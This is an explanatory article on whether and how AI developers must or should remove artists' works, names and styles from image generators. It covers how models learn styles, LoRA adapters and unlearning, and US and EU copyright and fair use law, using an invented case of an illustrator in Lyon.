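# What AI developers must remove, and what they ought to remove, when artists object to imitation of their style

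## What artists object to and what a developer can remove

Generative AI models can produce pictures, prose and music in the style of a named living, working artist. A user can type "a harbour at dusk in the style of", followed by an illustrator's name, and within seconds get a picture that the illustrator never made. Style here means the recurring manner of an artist's work (its line, palette, composition, subjects and tone), as distinct from any single work. Many artists object, and they have asked developers to delete their works, disable their names, or stop the imitation altogether. A developer can grant one of these requests without granting the others, and the law treats them differently.

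Artists' objections grew louder after image generators reached the public in 2022. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist who has illustrated Dungeons & Dragons and Magic: The Gathering, became the best-known early example. In March 2023, Creative Commons' *The Complex World of Style, Copyright, and Generative AI* cited an MIT Technology Review count that users had put his name into requests to Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, at least 93,000 times. The obvious worry is lost income, since a client who can get a Rutkowski-like dragon for almost nothing has less reason to commission one. Creative Commons also noted that artists may feel imitation devalues their years of work on a style, even if their income doesn't fall.

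The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, from July 2024, gathers many such complaints. Commenters told the Office that time and labour have always limited human imitators, whereas a generator can produce a practically unlimited supply of imitations. One anonymous artist reported that in November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation of McKernan's style. The Authors Guild complained that someone had already used AI to write the last two novels of George R. R. Martin's unfinished series. *When Style Becomes Substance* (Yi, 2026) adds the worry that a generator may use an artist's recognisable style to depict subjects the artist finds repugnant, and that the public will still associate the artist with them. Much of this is testimony from people with a stake in the outcome, and it does not measure how many commissions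 artists have lost. The Office still said that remedies should exist for this type of harm.

### How a name comes to summon a style

An image generator is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how developers set the weights. The weights start out random, so the network's first outputs are meaningless. The developer repeatedly runs training examples through the network, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error.

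For pictures, a popular version of this procedure is diffusion. The developer adds random visual noise to a captioned picture. The network then predicts the added noise from the noisy picture and the caption, and each wrong prediction leads to a small correction of the weights. Stable Diffusion's developer told the Office that training had used a filtered set of two billion captioned pictures. After training, a user can supply a caption alone. The system starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, using the caption to guide each step, until a new picture remains.

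A model learns artists' names from the captions on its training pictures. If a few hundred pictures carry the same illustrator's name and share a palette and a way of drawing faces, the name helps the network predict the picture under the noise, and training strengthens the link between the name and those features. This can happen without anyone programming or intending it. When a user later types the name, the model tends to produce a picture with those features.

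Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training pictures three versions of Stable Diffusion needed to imitate a style. Anyone could inspect these models' training data. The researchers collected two sets of 400 art styles, one classical and one modern, and estimated how many training pictures showed each style. Then they had the models generate 1,000 pictures per style, scored the resemblance to the originals automatically, and looked for the count at which the scores jumped. In versions 1.1 and 1.5, the jump came at 112 pictures for the classical set and 198 for the modern one; in version 2.1, it came at 185 and 241.

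These figures are rough. Training a new model for every possible count would have been too expensive, so Verma and colleagues compared different artists within the same model and assumed that each picture contributes equally. They checked the style scores against the judgement of a single art expert, who looked at 20 styles and mostly agreed. The counts can also miss pictures captioned with a different version of an artist's name. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa appeared to have only 19 pictures in the data, far too few, yet the model imitated his style well. Another 15,850 captions used "Mossa" alone. A developer who searches its dataset for one spelling of a name could therefore badly underestimate how many of the artist's pictures the model was trained on.

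Verma and colleagues measured imitation, where a style stays recognisable across many different requests. They distinguished it from memorisation, where a model retains training material closely enough to reproduce a specific picture. A model can imitate a style without memorising specific pictures.

Users do name artists in their prompts, but estimates of how often vary. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) sampled 10,000 prompts at random from users of the image generator Midjourney and found that 14.7% named one artist and 10.8% named several. *Glaze* (2023), a paper on a tool that protects artists against imitation, reports that more than 67% of the pieces displayed on one popular site for sharing AI art were made with prompts that named an artist. Both figures may be right, since the second covers only images that people chose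 to display.

The effect of an artist's name also depends on the length of the request and on the model. Su and colleagues generated pictures from requests with and without an artist's name and compared each pair on a scale where higher means more alike. For the model SDXL, the average was 0.57 for short requests and 0.74 for long ones, so the name made less difference when the request contained more other words. In two more recent models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, names often had little or no effect. Su and colleagues suspect that the developers had filtered the training data, but note that a user who describes the style in words may still get it.

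Typing an artist's name into a model never worked well for artists with little work online. Their imitators instead train an existing model a little further on a handful of the artist's pictures. According to *Glaze*, this is what happened in the first well-known incident of style imitation, when a Reddit user trained a model on the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and gave it away. Today imitators usually make an adapter, a small add-on file that makes a model imitate one artist or subject. The most common type is the LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), which needs as few as 10 to 20 images, according to *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024).

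### Five things an artist may want removed

The works in the training data are the easiest to remove, because they are files, or links to files, in a collection that the developer can search and edit. If the developer deletes them, future models trained on that collection will not learn from them, but models already trained will not change.

Influence on the trained model is much harder to remove. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can find and delete one picture inside a model's weights as one would delete a row from a database. The dependable method is to train a new model from scratch without the picture, which is often prohibitively expensive. The paper argues that even a model trained without any copyrighted images of Spider-Man might still draw something close to him, because models generalise from the remaining data.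 A style is more diffuse than a character because it is spread over many works, and it may survive in the work of fans and followers. Developers can instead try concept erasure, which means editing the trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen subject or style. Bogen and colleagues class such edits as suppression, since they make an output less likely without guaranteeing that no trace of the training material remains.

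An artist may object most to other people using their name as a prompt. A developer can prevent this through name blocking, in which software around the model refuses or rewrites requests that mention the artist. This requires no retraining, but the model can still imitate the style, and a user may get around the block by describing the style without naming the artist.

Particular outputs are pictures that already exist. The developer can delete those on its own servers and add a filter that checks new pictures against them, but it cannot remove copies that users have downloaded and posted elsewhere.

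Adapters made by users raise the question of whose product the artist is objecting to. By late 2024 Civitai, a site for sharing such files, hosted more than 225,000 add-on models, and *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* reports that 97% of them were LoRAs. Hugging Face, a general platform for AI models, hosts them too. *Spanning the Visual Analogy Space with a Weight Basis of LoRAs* (2026) used 18 from there. Most have generic labels such as watercolour or pop art, but one is named after Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation house whose look spread widely on social media in 2025. An adapter can work on top of a model whose developer never copied any of the artist's pictures. The developer can take an adapter down if it also runs the site that hosts the file, but it can do little about a file on someone else's site or a user's own computer.

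### Law, ethics and policy

Several bodies of law bear on these five things, and none of them was written with style imitation in mind.

Copyright lets the maker of an original work control copying of its protected expression, the concrete content of that work. Under the idea-expression dichotomy, it never covers the idea, method or manner behind the work, and Yi explains that courts in the United States have commonly treated style as unprotected. Those courts decide whether an output infringes by asking whether it is substantially similar to an earlier work, meaning that it takes enough of that work's protected expression. Whether a developer may copy works for training is a separate question. In the United States, it depends on fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying after a court weighs four statutory factors. A group of artists has been suing Stability AI, the company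 behind Stable Diffusion. The European Union has a text and data mining exception, which allows copying for automated analysis, but commercial users can rely on it only where the rightholder has not made a rights reservation, a statement that the works may not be mined.

Moral rights are an author's personal rights to receive credit for a work and to object to harmful treatment of it. They are separate from the right to exploit the work.

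The right of publicity, mostly a matter of state law in the United States, lets people control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. A person can claim false endorsement when a business has misled the public into thinking that the person approved of its product or was connected with it.

A legal duty is one that a court or regulator can enforce. An ethical duty rests on reasons that hold whether or not anyone can enforce them, such as the harm an imitation does to the person imitated. A voluntary policy is something a company chooses to do, from conscience or prudence, and can usually drop. People arguing about AI and art easily confuse the three. For example, OpenAI designed its image generator DALL·E 3 to decline requests for the style of a living artist, but this does not by itself show that the law requires such a rule. Concerns about harm can also be serious without leading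 to a legal duty. The U.S. Copyright Office, which mentions OpenAI's rule, accepted that the artists' concerns were serious but declined to recommend a new federal right that would cover style, partly because later artists need to be free to build on earlier ones and partly because other laws might already reach the unfair cases.

### The illustrator in Lyon

In this invented case, a living illustrator in Lyon has 400 pictures online. A developer copied 150 of them in 2022. In January 2024 the illustrator reserved her rights against data mining. In 2025 the developer copied the other 250, of which 60 had been on the United States copyright register since 2024. The developer trained its model in the United States and offers it there and in the European Union.

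If the captions gave her name, 400 pictures would have been enough for imitation in the models that Verma and colleagues studied, while the first 150 alone would have fallen short of their figures for modern styles. A user has in any case made an adapter that carries her name. She writes to the developer and asks it to do five things:

- delete all 400 pictures;
- block her name;
- stop the model drawing in her manner;
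- delete the user's adapter;
- withdraw three outputs.

Output A is nearly a copy of one of her pictures. Output B shows a scene she never drew, in her style. Output C is also a new scene in her style, but it has a garbled version of her signature in the corner.

Output C closely resembles real cases. In October 2026, The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026) drew attention to an investigation by Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab, a journalism publication, into how ChatGPT adds real cartoonists' signatures to fake New Yorker cartoons. May (2026) reproduces one of the fakes in *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well*. The cartoon shows Dolly Parton and Tim Curry among heavenly clouds, with "BLOPER", the signature of the cartoonist Brendan Loper, in the bottom right corner.

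## Deciding whether an output copies a work or only its style

Output A nearly reproduces one of the illustrator's pictures, and output B shows a scene she never drew. Copyright law treats these two cases very differently, but many real outputs fall between them. A generated picture might share an artist's palette, her palette and way of drawing faces, or both of those and the layout of one particular street scene. At some point imitating a style becomes copying a work, and courts in the United States and the European Union use different tests to find that point.

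### The rule in the United States

In the United States, the Copyright Act codifies the idea-expression dichotomy at 17 U.S.C. 102(b). Copyright in a work does not cover any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery" in it, however the author describes or illustrates it. The list doesn't include "style", so courts have had to decide whether a style falls under any of these terms.

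The rule goes back to the Supreme Court's 1879 decision in Baker v. Selden. Charles Selden had written a book explaining a method of bookkeeping, and the copyright owner tried to stop a competitor from using the method. The Court refused, because anyone who wants exclusive rights in a method has to apply for a patent. It gave the example that someone who writes a book on perspective can have a copyright in the book but cannot stop readers from drawing in perspective, even if nobody had ever drawn that way before. Buccafusco, in *Copyrighting Style*, a 2025 law review article, reads this as treating an artist's manner of drawing as a technique that anyone may use. The Court also made clear that a particular picture made for people to enjoy could have its own copyright.

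There are practical reasons to protect methods through patents rather than copyright. Patent offices examine inventions for novelty, and patents last 20 years. Copyright arises as soon as someone records a minimally creative work and lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. If copyright covered techniques, the inventor of a way of painting light could control it for a century or more without anyone checking that it was new.

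It is harder to say where a technique or idea ends and expression begins. In Nichols v. Universal Pictures, a 1930 case about a play and a film in which the children of feuding families fall in love, Judge Learned Hand pointed out that one can describe any play in more and more general terms until only its theme or title remains. At some point the description becomes too general for copyright to cover, and Hand thought that nobody could ever fix that point. The same problem arises with pictures. "Boats with thick outlines and muted colours" describes a manner, and "a red-hulled boat at the lower left, lit from behind, with three gulls above the mast" comes close to describing one picture, but many descriptions fall between the two.

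### How a court compares two works

The artist must first point to a particular work. Copyright attaches to each work separately, so she cannot normally compare the defendant's picture with her whole body of work. The painter Maya Hayuk sued Starbucks over advertisements with overlapping coloured rays. She argued that the campaign took the "core" of her work, not that any advertisement closely copied one of her paintings. The court rejected the argument because it could not see how this differed from a claim to her style. A court in Colorado likewise refused to protect the "creative gestalt" of a jewellery designer's work, because the concept was too vague to apply predictably. Artists who complain about AI imitation often have this problem, since they are upset by the likeness to everything they have made.

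The artist then has to show that the defendant copied the work, because two people who independently draw the same thing do not infringe each other's copyright. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so plaintiffs usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share features unlikely to arise by chance, which lawyers call probative similarity. An artist who can prove that her picture was in a model's training data should be able to establish access fairly easily. Style can be useful evidence at this stage even if copyright does not cover it, because an odd way of drawing hands may suggest where a picture came from.

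Copying alone does not settle the case, since the defendant may have copied only things that anyone can use. In *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney*, Lynne Freeman accused Tracy Wolff of taking her Crave novels from Freeman's unpublished manuscript. Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026) reports that the record contained no evidence that Wolff had seen the drafts, but that the court assumed access and probative similarity so that it could concentrate on substantial similarity. The court ruled for Wolff in March 2026 because the books were alike only in ways common to young-adult fantasy romances.

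To decide whether two works are substantially similar, courts set aside the ideas, techniques and stock elements of a genre and compare what remains. An original combination of common elements can still be protected expression. In Rentmeester v. Nike, a photographer had taken a picture of Michael Jordan leaping towards a basketball hoop. His copyright covered the particular way he had combined choices such as camera angle and lighting, but not the individual choices or the idea of Jordan leaping. Nike won because its photographer had combined those choices differently.

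Courts then compare the protected parts, and the method depends on where the case is heard. In New York, federal courts ask whether an ordinary observer would think the later work had been taken from the earlier one. If the earlier work mixes protected and unprotected material, the observer must be "more discerning" and discount the unprotected material. Courts in California, where many AI companies are based, use two tests that go back to Krofft v. McDonald's, a 1977 case in which the makers of the television show H.R. Pufnstuf accused McDonald's of copying their characters. The extrinsic test compares objective features, such as subject, setting, shapes and colours, and experts can help with it. The intrinsic test concerns an ordinary person's overall response to the two works, and a jury usually decides it. The plaintiff must satisfy both tests. If there are only a few ways to express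 an idea, the court may require the works to be virtually identical.

Style can still influence these comparisons. An ordinary observer who glances at two pictures may notice the line and palette first and find it hard to ignore them when judging whether one copies the other. Buccafusco therefore wants courts to compare specific features rather than ask how works "feel".

### Steinberg and the film poster

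The best-known case in which a court counted style in the artist's favour is Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures (1987). Saul Steinberg had drawn a famous New Yorker cover that showed a few blocks of Manhattan in detail and the rest of the world as a small strip beyond the river. For its film *Moscow on the Hudson*, Columbia hired an illustrator to make a poster modelled on the cover. The poster faced the opposite way, showed a somewhat different city and included three characters from the film.

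The court agreed that Steinberg did not own the idea of a map of the world drawn from a self-centred, short-sighted viewpoint, but found that the poster had copied much more than that. Both pictures showed a view down over the edge of Manhattan and across a river, with about four city blocks drawn in detail and less detail towards the horizon. Both had a narrow blue wash for the sky, a red band on the horizon and childlike, spiky lettering. The judge also relied on the sketchy, whimsical style of the drawing, and wrote that "style is one ingredient of 'expression'".

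Later plaintiffs have often quoted that sentence. But the poster copied the layout and subject of a particular picture as well as its style, so the court didn't have to decide whether copying the style alone would have been enough. Buccafusco also criticises the court for confusing whether the illustrator had copied with whether he had copied too much. The judge seemed impressed that the features were recognisable hallmarks of Steinberg, which is good evidence of where the poster came from but doesn't show that Steinberg could own them. The decision is much more useful to an artist whose composition reappears in an AI output with the details changed than to one whose style reappears in a new scene.

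In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled against a book that sent Star Trek characters to places resembling the illustrations in Dr. Seuss's children's book *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* The court mentioned how recognisable Dr. Seuss's works were, but the plaintiff could also point to particular books and illustrations. In a 1987 case about television commercials, a court was willing to protect a combination of rapid editing, close-ups, camera angles, hairstyle and décor. This went further towards protecting a style, although the plaintiff still relied on specific commercials.

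### Claims to a "look" in recent lawsuits

Plaintiffs in AI cases have also had difficulty showing that an output copies a work and not only a style. The artists suing Stability AI argued in their first complaint that every output was derived from their pictures because the model had learned from copies of them. But they conceded that an output was generally unlikely to closely match any specific training image. Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* reports that Judge William Orrick was not convinced that the claims about outputs could succeed without substantial similarity to the artists' works. He let the artists amend their complaint.

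Judge Vince Chhabria took a similar view of prose in Kadrey v. Meta (2025). Authors had argued that Llama, Meta's language model, would imitate their writing if users asked it to. Chhabria replied that this showed at most that Meta wanted a model that could write in certain styles, and that copyright covers only expression. He was ruling on fair use, so he was not comparing a particular output with a particular book.

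In July 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed the freelance artist Robert Santora's claims over book covers that the publisher Hachette had allegedly made with AI. Santora had designed covers for the novelist Sandra Brown. According to *Romancing the AI*, written by the California law firm Farella Braun + Martel when he sued in 2025, he alleged that newer covers borrowed the "look and feel" of his designs, including Brown's name in large sans-serif letters and a cleaner, more unified appearance. The firm expected trouble with this argument because nobody can own a big typeface or a sleek layout, but thought that a specific combination of layout, colours and lettering might qualify for protection. The judge found that Santora had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. The headline's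 "for now" suggests that he may get another chance. The reported reason for the dismissal would apply equally to covers by a human designer.

A larger dispute over a look is still before a court in California. In July 2026 EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, sued Stability AI and other companies. Its *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) alleges that about 104,000 of its photographs were in the datasets used to train Stable Diffusion. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) describes the three motions to dismiss filed on 12 October. Stability AI argues, among other things, that EVOX's claim about outputs is an attempt to own a photographic "look" made up of white backgrounds, a certain camera height and certain lighting. The court has not ruled on this argument, and the hearing is set for 11 January 2027.

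Stability AI has a strong argument if EVOX is objecting to clean catalogue photographs in general, which many photographers could have taken. Under Rentmeester, however, EVOX could still argue that a generated picture repeats the combination of choices in one of its photographs. This is more plausible here than for most art, because a user who asks for a particular model of car on a white background may get the same object, angle and lighting as in an EVOX photograph. EVOX would still have to show that its choices were original and not just the usual way to photograph a car for sale.

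Other plaintiffs have got further by pointing to particular outputs. In October 2025 a New York court refused to dismiss a copyright case brought by authors against OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2025) reports that the court found their allegations sufficient for at least some of ChatGPT's outputs. The ruling did not establish that those outputs infringed.

### Whether anyone can separate style from expression

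Yi says that American courts commonly treat style as unprotected. Buccafusco finds the cases more evenly divided. A court in 1972 explained that Picasso might have a copyright in a Cubist portrait of three women, but that any other artist could paint three women in a Cubist manner without copying Picasso's version. Steinberg appears to favor protecting style. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because courts that spoke of protecting style usually had a particular work in front of them that the defendant had followed closely. One exception is a case about a Honda commercial, in which a court let MGM rely on the style of a whole series of James Bond films, though the commercial was not especially close to any one scene.

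The deeper objection is that idea and expression cannot be separated in visual art. Judge Lewis Kaplan made this argument in a 2005 case about a brewer's advertisement that recreated a photograph of a young man in a white T-shirt and heavy jewellery. He reasoned that an artist's idea includes depicting a particular subject in a particular way. The legal scholar Allen Rosen has called the boundary between idea and expression arbitrary, because there are endless gradations between a general idea and a detailed version of it. Benjamin Sobel, another scholar, considers "you can't copyright a style" an unhelpful slogan. It is plainly true of a broad style such as anime, but visual artists also use "style" for details specific enough to be protected expression, so the slogan may give AI users false comfort.

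Buccafusco treats a copyrighted work as a union of form and subject, which an imitator infringes only by taking both, so courts need not decide whether style itself is protected. He draws on the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who thought that an artist's choice of subjects was part of the artist's style. Someone who asks a generator for the rapper Snoop Dogg in the style of the painter Jean-Michel Basquiat would be safe, because Basquiat apparently never painted him. A request for the artist Fab 5 Freddy in the same style would need a closer look, because Basquiat did paint him and the output might resemble that portrait. Steinberg would still win against Columbia Pictures, but he could not object to a similar view of Washington or Beijing.

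This test fits most of the cases and is easy to explain to a developer, but the subject can be hard to define. If an artist has painted a harbour in Marseille at dusk, it isn't obvious whether a generated harbour in Genoa at dawn has the same subject. A judge could define the subject as a harbour or as a particular city, and that choice might decide the case. The test also seems too generous to people who copy invented characters. A generator might put an illustrator's distinctive fox detective in a new city, which changes the scene but still takes something she created. Buccafusco accepts that the test would probably have reversed McDonald's loss in Krofft, because a lizard and a man with a cheeseburger for a head are different subjects. For abstract painting, which has no obvious subject, the test can compare only form.

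The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet would go further and limit copyright in images to exact duplication, so courts would no longer have to judge styles. But few artists would welcome this rule, because it would let a company do what Columbia Pictures did and change enough details of a famous picture to use it without paying.

Many artists want stronger protection for style, but the usual objection is that it would let individuals control whole genres. The first Impressionist could have stopped other people from painting with short dabs of bright colour. Someone who learned by studying an older painter, as artists have always done, could face a legal threat for painting her own town in the same style. Artists could also lose the freedom to use their own style. If a painter sold the copyright in one picture and kept the others, both the painter and the buyer might claim the shared style, and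 the painter could infringe by continuing to paint in it. A rule that protected only recognisable styles would also give famous artists broader rights than unknown ones.

These are strong reasons against giving an artist a general copyright in a style, but they don't answer artists' complaint about the quantity of imitations. That complaint could be justified even if no output copies a work. Lawyers call one version of it market dilution, which is relevant to whether the training copies were lawful. A right that applied only to machine-made imitations wouldn't restrict human students, but someone would still have to define each protected style and decide which outputs were close enough to it.

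### The European test for infringement

The European Union also limits copyright to expression. In December 2025, its highest court clarified the infringement test in Mio/konektra, two joined cases about furniture. Manufacturers in Sweden and Switzerland had accused retailers of copying their designs, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025). The Swedish dispute concerned dining tables. The judgment is relevant to pictures because the Court held that useful objects have to meet the same requirements for copyright as other works.

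According to IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025), a summary on a site that publishes intellectual property judgments, a court has to decide whether the later object recognisably reproduces creative elements of the protected work, meaning those that reflect the author's own free choices. It does not matter whether the two objects make the same overall visual impression, or how original the earlier work was. A court also cannot refuse protection merely because someone else could independently have created something similar. Rosati (2025) calls this a recognisability approach in *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment*.

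This could hurt an artist because she cannot rely on an overall resemblance, which is often the most striking thing about a stylistic imitation. It could also help her, because if a generator reproduces one creative detail of her picture, such as an unusual figure, she may have a claim even if the rest of the output looks nothing like her work. In the United States she would more often have to persuade a jury that an ordinary observer would find the two works similar.

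She would also have to set out in detail which elements of a particular picture are creative. Mondaq's *The Fender Stratocaster before the Regional Court of Düsseldorf* describes the first German decision to apply the new test to a work of applied art, in which the court did this for an electric guitar. If the illustrator listed only thick outlines, muted colours and a melancholy mood, she would have described her style without showing the court a work that was copied.

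### When the European Union allows pastiche

Even an output that reproduces protected elements may be lawful in Europe if it is a pastiche. EU law lets member states allow caricature, parody and pastiche without the rightholder's permission, and France, where the illustrator lives, allows all three. The meaning of pastiche was unclear until 14 April 2026, when the Court of Justice defined it in a case known as Pelham II.

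In 1997, the producers of the song "Nur mir" looped, without permission, about two seconds of rhythm from "Metall auf Metall", a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk. Germany introduced an exception for pastiche on 7 June 2021. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026) explains whether the song could rely on the exception from that date.

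A pastiche must evoke one or more existing works while being noticeably different from them. It must also use some of their characteristic elements that copyright protects, and use them to enter into a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with those works. That dialogue can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, a joke or a criticism. A pastiche does not have to be funny, but the pastiche exception does not cover every creative use of someone else's material.

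The test for pastiche is objective. It is enough that someone familiar with the earlier work would recognise the new one as a pastiche, whether or not its maker intended it to be. The Court also excluded plagiarism and concealed imitation, so a person who openly plays with another artist's work may have a defence that someone passing off the same borrowing as original does not. It is less clear how a judge should distinguish the two when intention doesn't matter. A caption naming the source might make the reference more obvious, but the test does not expressly require credit.

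The Court left the German Federal Court of Justice to decide the dispute. That court had already noted findings that "Nur mir" engaged artistically with the rhythm and belonged to a different genre. These findings seem favourable to the song's producers.

TechnoLlama's *Pastiche?*, a blog post by the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz, argues that the definition covers a substantial share of what image generators do. For example, a generated image of a llama in the style of Gustav Klimt evokes Klimt but differs from any one of his paintings, and a viewer can recognise its gold and ornamental patterns as a tribute. The objective test helps because a court no longer needs to find intentions, which an image generator lacks. Guadamuz adds that the user does have intentions, so the defence might work even if a court looked for them.

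The argument is persuasive about intention but less so about scope, because it skips the question of whether the output uses anything protected by copyright. Pastiche is an exception to copyright, and the Court's definition requires the new work to use protected elements. If the llama borrows only Klimt's general manner, such as gold ornament, it doesn't infringe anything and needs no exception. (Klimt died in 1918, so his paintings are out of copyright in the European Union anyway.) Another of Guadamuz's examples, Superman as painted by Caspar David Friedrich, is a better test, because the red cape and the shield with an S come from a character that is still in copyright. The pastiche exception matters most for outputs like this, which use recognisable, protected elements but also do something new with them.

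Guadamuz also limits the argument. A picture that a model has memorised is a copy rather than a dialogue, and an output that reflects the average of thousands of fantasy landscapes may not refer to any particular work. EU law separately requires that even a genuine pastiche not conflict with the normal exploitation of the original or unreasonably harm its owner's legitimate interests. This could be the most important limit for a company that sells imitations on a large scale, because its service might replace a painter's commissions, which one person's joke about a painting is unlikely to do. The United Kingdom has a nearly identical exception, but its courts do not have to follow Pelham II. That judgment concerned a song and did not decide how any of this applies to AI.

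### The illustrator's outputs

Output A nearly copies a single picture, so the illustrator can compare it with a specific work. The developer copied all 400 of her pictures for training, so she should have little trouble proving access in the United States. An ordinary observer would probably see the output as taken from her picture. If the picture shows a famous building from the usual viewpoint, the court should disregard the likeness that comes from the building, but the likeness in her choices of composition, colour and detail would probably remain. The European test leads to the same result, since a near copy reproduces her creative elements recognisably. Pastiche is a poor defence because the output is not noticeably different from her work and does not appear to comment on it or pay tribute to it.

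Output B is probably lawful in both jurisdictions if it borrows only her style. The developer should still compare it with her individual pictures, because even a new scene might reuse a character she invented, or take the layout of one of her Lyon streets and change the buildings, as the illustrator in the Steinberg case changed the city. She could then have a claim in either jurisdiction. In France, the developer might defend this borrowing as pastiche, but would have to show that someone who knows her work would recognise an artistic dialogue with it. Output C gets the same copyright analysis, but the signature raises separate questions about her name.

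Copyright in her pictures cannot support her demand that the model stop drawing in her manner, because the developer would have to block output B and many other scenes that take nothing protected from her works. Copyright can still give the developer a reason to restrict some requests. The riskiest requests combine her name with a subject she has already drawn, because the output may then match a particular picture in both form and subject. Her 400 online pictures will include many of her favourite subjects, so a user who asks for a bridge over the Saône at night in her style could easily get something close to a bridge she has drawn.

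## Deciding whether United States law allows the training copies

An artist cannot own her style, but she usually owns the copyright in the pictures a model learned it from. A developer makes a copy when it downloads a picture for training, and often makes more copies when it resizes and stores the file. The artist can sue over those copies even if no output resembles one of her works. A developer without a licence will normally argue that the copying was fair use, a defence it has to prove.

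### The four fair use factors

Courts weigh four factors from the Copyright Act, without a fixed formula. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A transformative use, meaning one that serves a different purpose from the original, is easier to defend. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on this for language models within two days of each other. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a case that authors brought against the developer of the Claude models, Judge William Alsup found the training "exceedingly transformative" and compared it to a reader learning to write. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Chhabria also found the training highly transformative, because people read books for entertainment or education, whereas Meta used them to build a tool with many functions.

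This reasoning is harder to apply to an image generator, because many of its users want the kind of pictures illustrators sell. In Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith (2023), the Supreme Court considered a picture of the musician Prince that Warhol had made from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph. The foundation had licensed the picture to a magazine that wanted a portrait of Prince, and the photograph would normally be used for the same purpose. The first factor therefore favoured Goldsmith, even though Warhol's style was recognisable.

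The U.S. Copyright Office, in its 2025 report on training, treated transformation as a matter of degree. It said that training a general model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative, but that training on one type of work to appeal to the same audience is modestly transformative at best. A general image generator is closer to the first case, while an adapter made from 20 pictures by one illustrator is much closer to the second.

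The second factor is the nature of the copied work. Drawings and paintings are creative, so this factor favours artists, though it seldom decides a case. A developer might reply that it copied the pictures only to learn their style, which nobody owns. Courts have accepted a similar argument about software. In Sega v. Accolade (1992), a federal appeals court let a game maker copy Sega's code to learn the unprotected technical requirements for running games on Sega's console. Meta made a similar argument about books, but Chhabria replied that Llama had learned from word choice, word order and syntax, which are how authors express their ideas. An artist could say much the same about line and composition.

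The third factor is how much of the work the developer took. Image developers usually copy whole pictures, which would normally count against them, but courts also ask whether the purpose required the whole work and how much of it reached the public. Alsup and Chhabria both found that this factor favoured the developers. A developer whose generator produces near copies like output A would have a weaker case. The Copyright Office thought that safeguards against infringing outputs could help a developer on this factor, so filtering outputs may also help defend the training.

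The fourth factor is the effect on the work's potential market or value, and style imitation matters most here. A generator can harm an artist's market by producing copies of her pictures. It can also deprive her of fees for licensing her work as training data. It can also supply so many competing pictures that hers become harder to sell, which is called market dilution.

Judges disagree about whether to count lost licence fees. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to. Chhabria considered the argument circular, because an artist loses a fee only if the developer needed her permission. In February 2025 a Delaware court took the opposite view in Thomson Reuters v. Ross, a case about a legal search engine. The judge concluded that the effect on "a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Sag (2025), *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*). The Copyright Alliance,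 which represents copyright owners, now argues in a court brief that such a market plainly exists, and cites licensing deals by Getty Images, Universal Music and The New York Times. These deals make the loss easier to measure, but the argument is still circular, because companies sometimes pay for a licence to avoid a lawsuit they might have won.

### Whether a flood of competing works counts as harm

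Chhabria thought that market dilution should count. A language model can produce an enormous number of works with very little human effort, so a company could use copyrighted books to build a product that floods the market with competing works. Readers who want a romance or a spy novel might be happy with a generated one, which would give human authors less reason to write. He expected the effect to vary, since Agatha Christie's readers might well stay loyal, but a new crime writer might never find enough readers to keep going. He wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal "in many circumstances".

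Meta still won, because the authors had barely argued dilution and had no useful evidence that Llama had reduced their sales or was likely to. Meta's expert analysis had found no effect. Chhabria stressed that he had ruled against 13 authors who, in his view, had made the wrong arguments and failed to support the right one, and that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful in general.

The Copyright Office had endorsed the theory in May 2025. It relied partly on the wording of the Copyright Act, which refers to the "effect" of a use on the potential market without limiting this to lost sales from copies. The Office accepted that copyright does not protect style as such, but argued that a model's stylistic imitations can damage a creator's market even when no output is substantially similar to a particular work. It acknowledged that this was uncharted territory, and courts do not have to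 follow its view.

In Bartz, Judge Alsup rejected the authors' argument that training would lead to an explosion of works competing with their own. He answered that they could make the same complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well, and that the Copyright Act is meant to encourage original works, not to shield authors from competition. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users infringing copies of their books, so the competition they feared would come from new works.

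Chhabria thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren was poor. A child who learns from books may write a few of her own, but one person with a language model can generate countless works in a fraction of the time. He is right that the analogy leaves out scale, which is what artists complain about most. But Alsup's argument doesn't depend entirely on the analogy. Copyright normally allows people to compete by using unprotected ideas and methods, and it isn't obvious why this should change when they compete very effectively.

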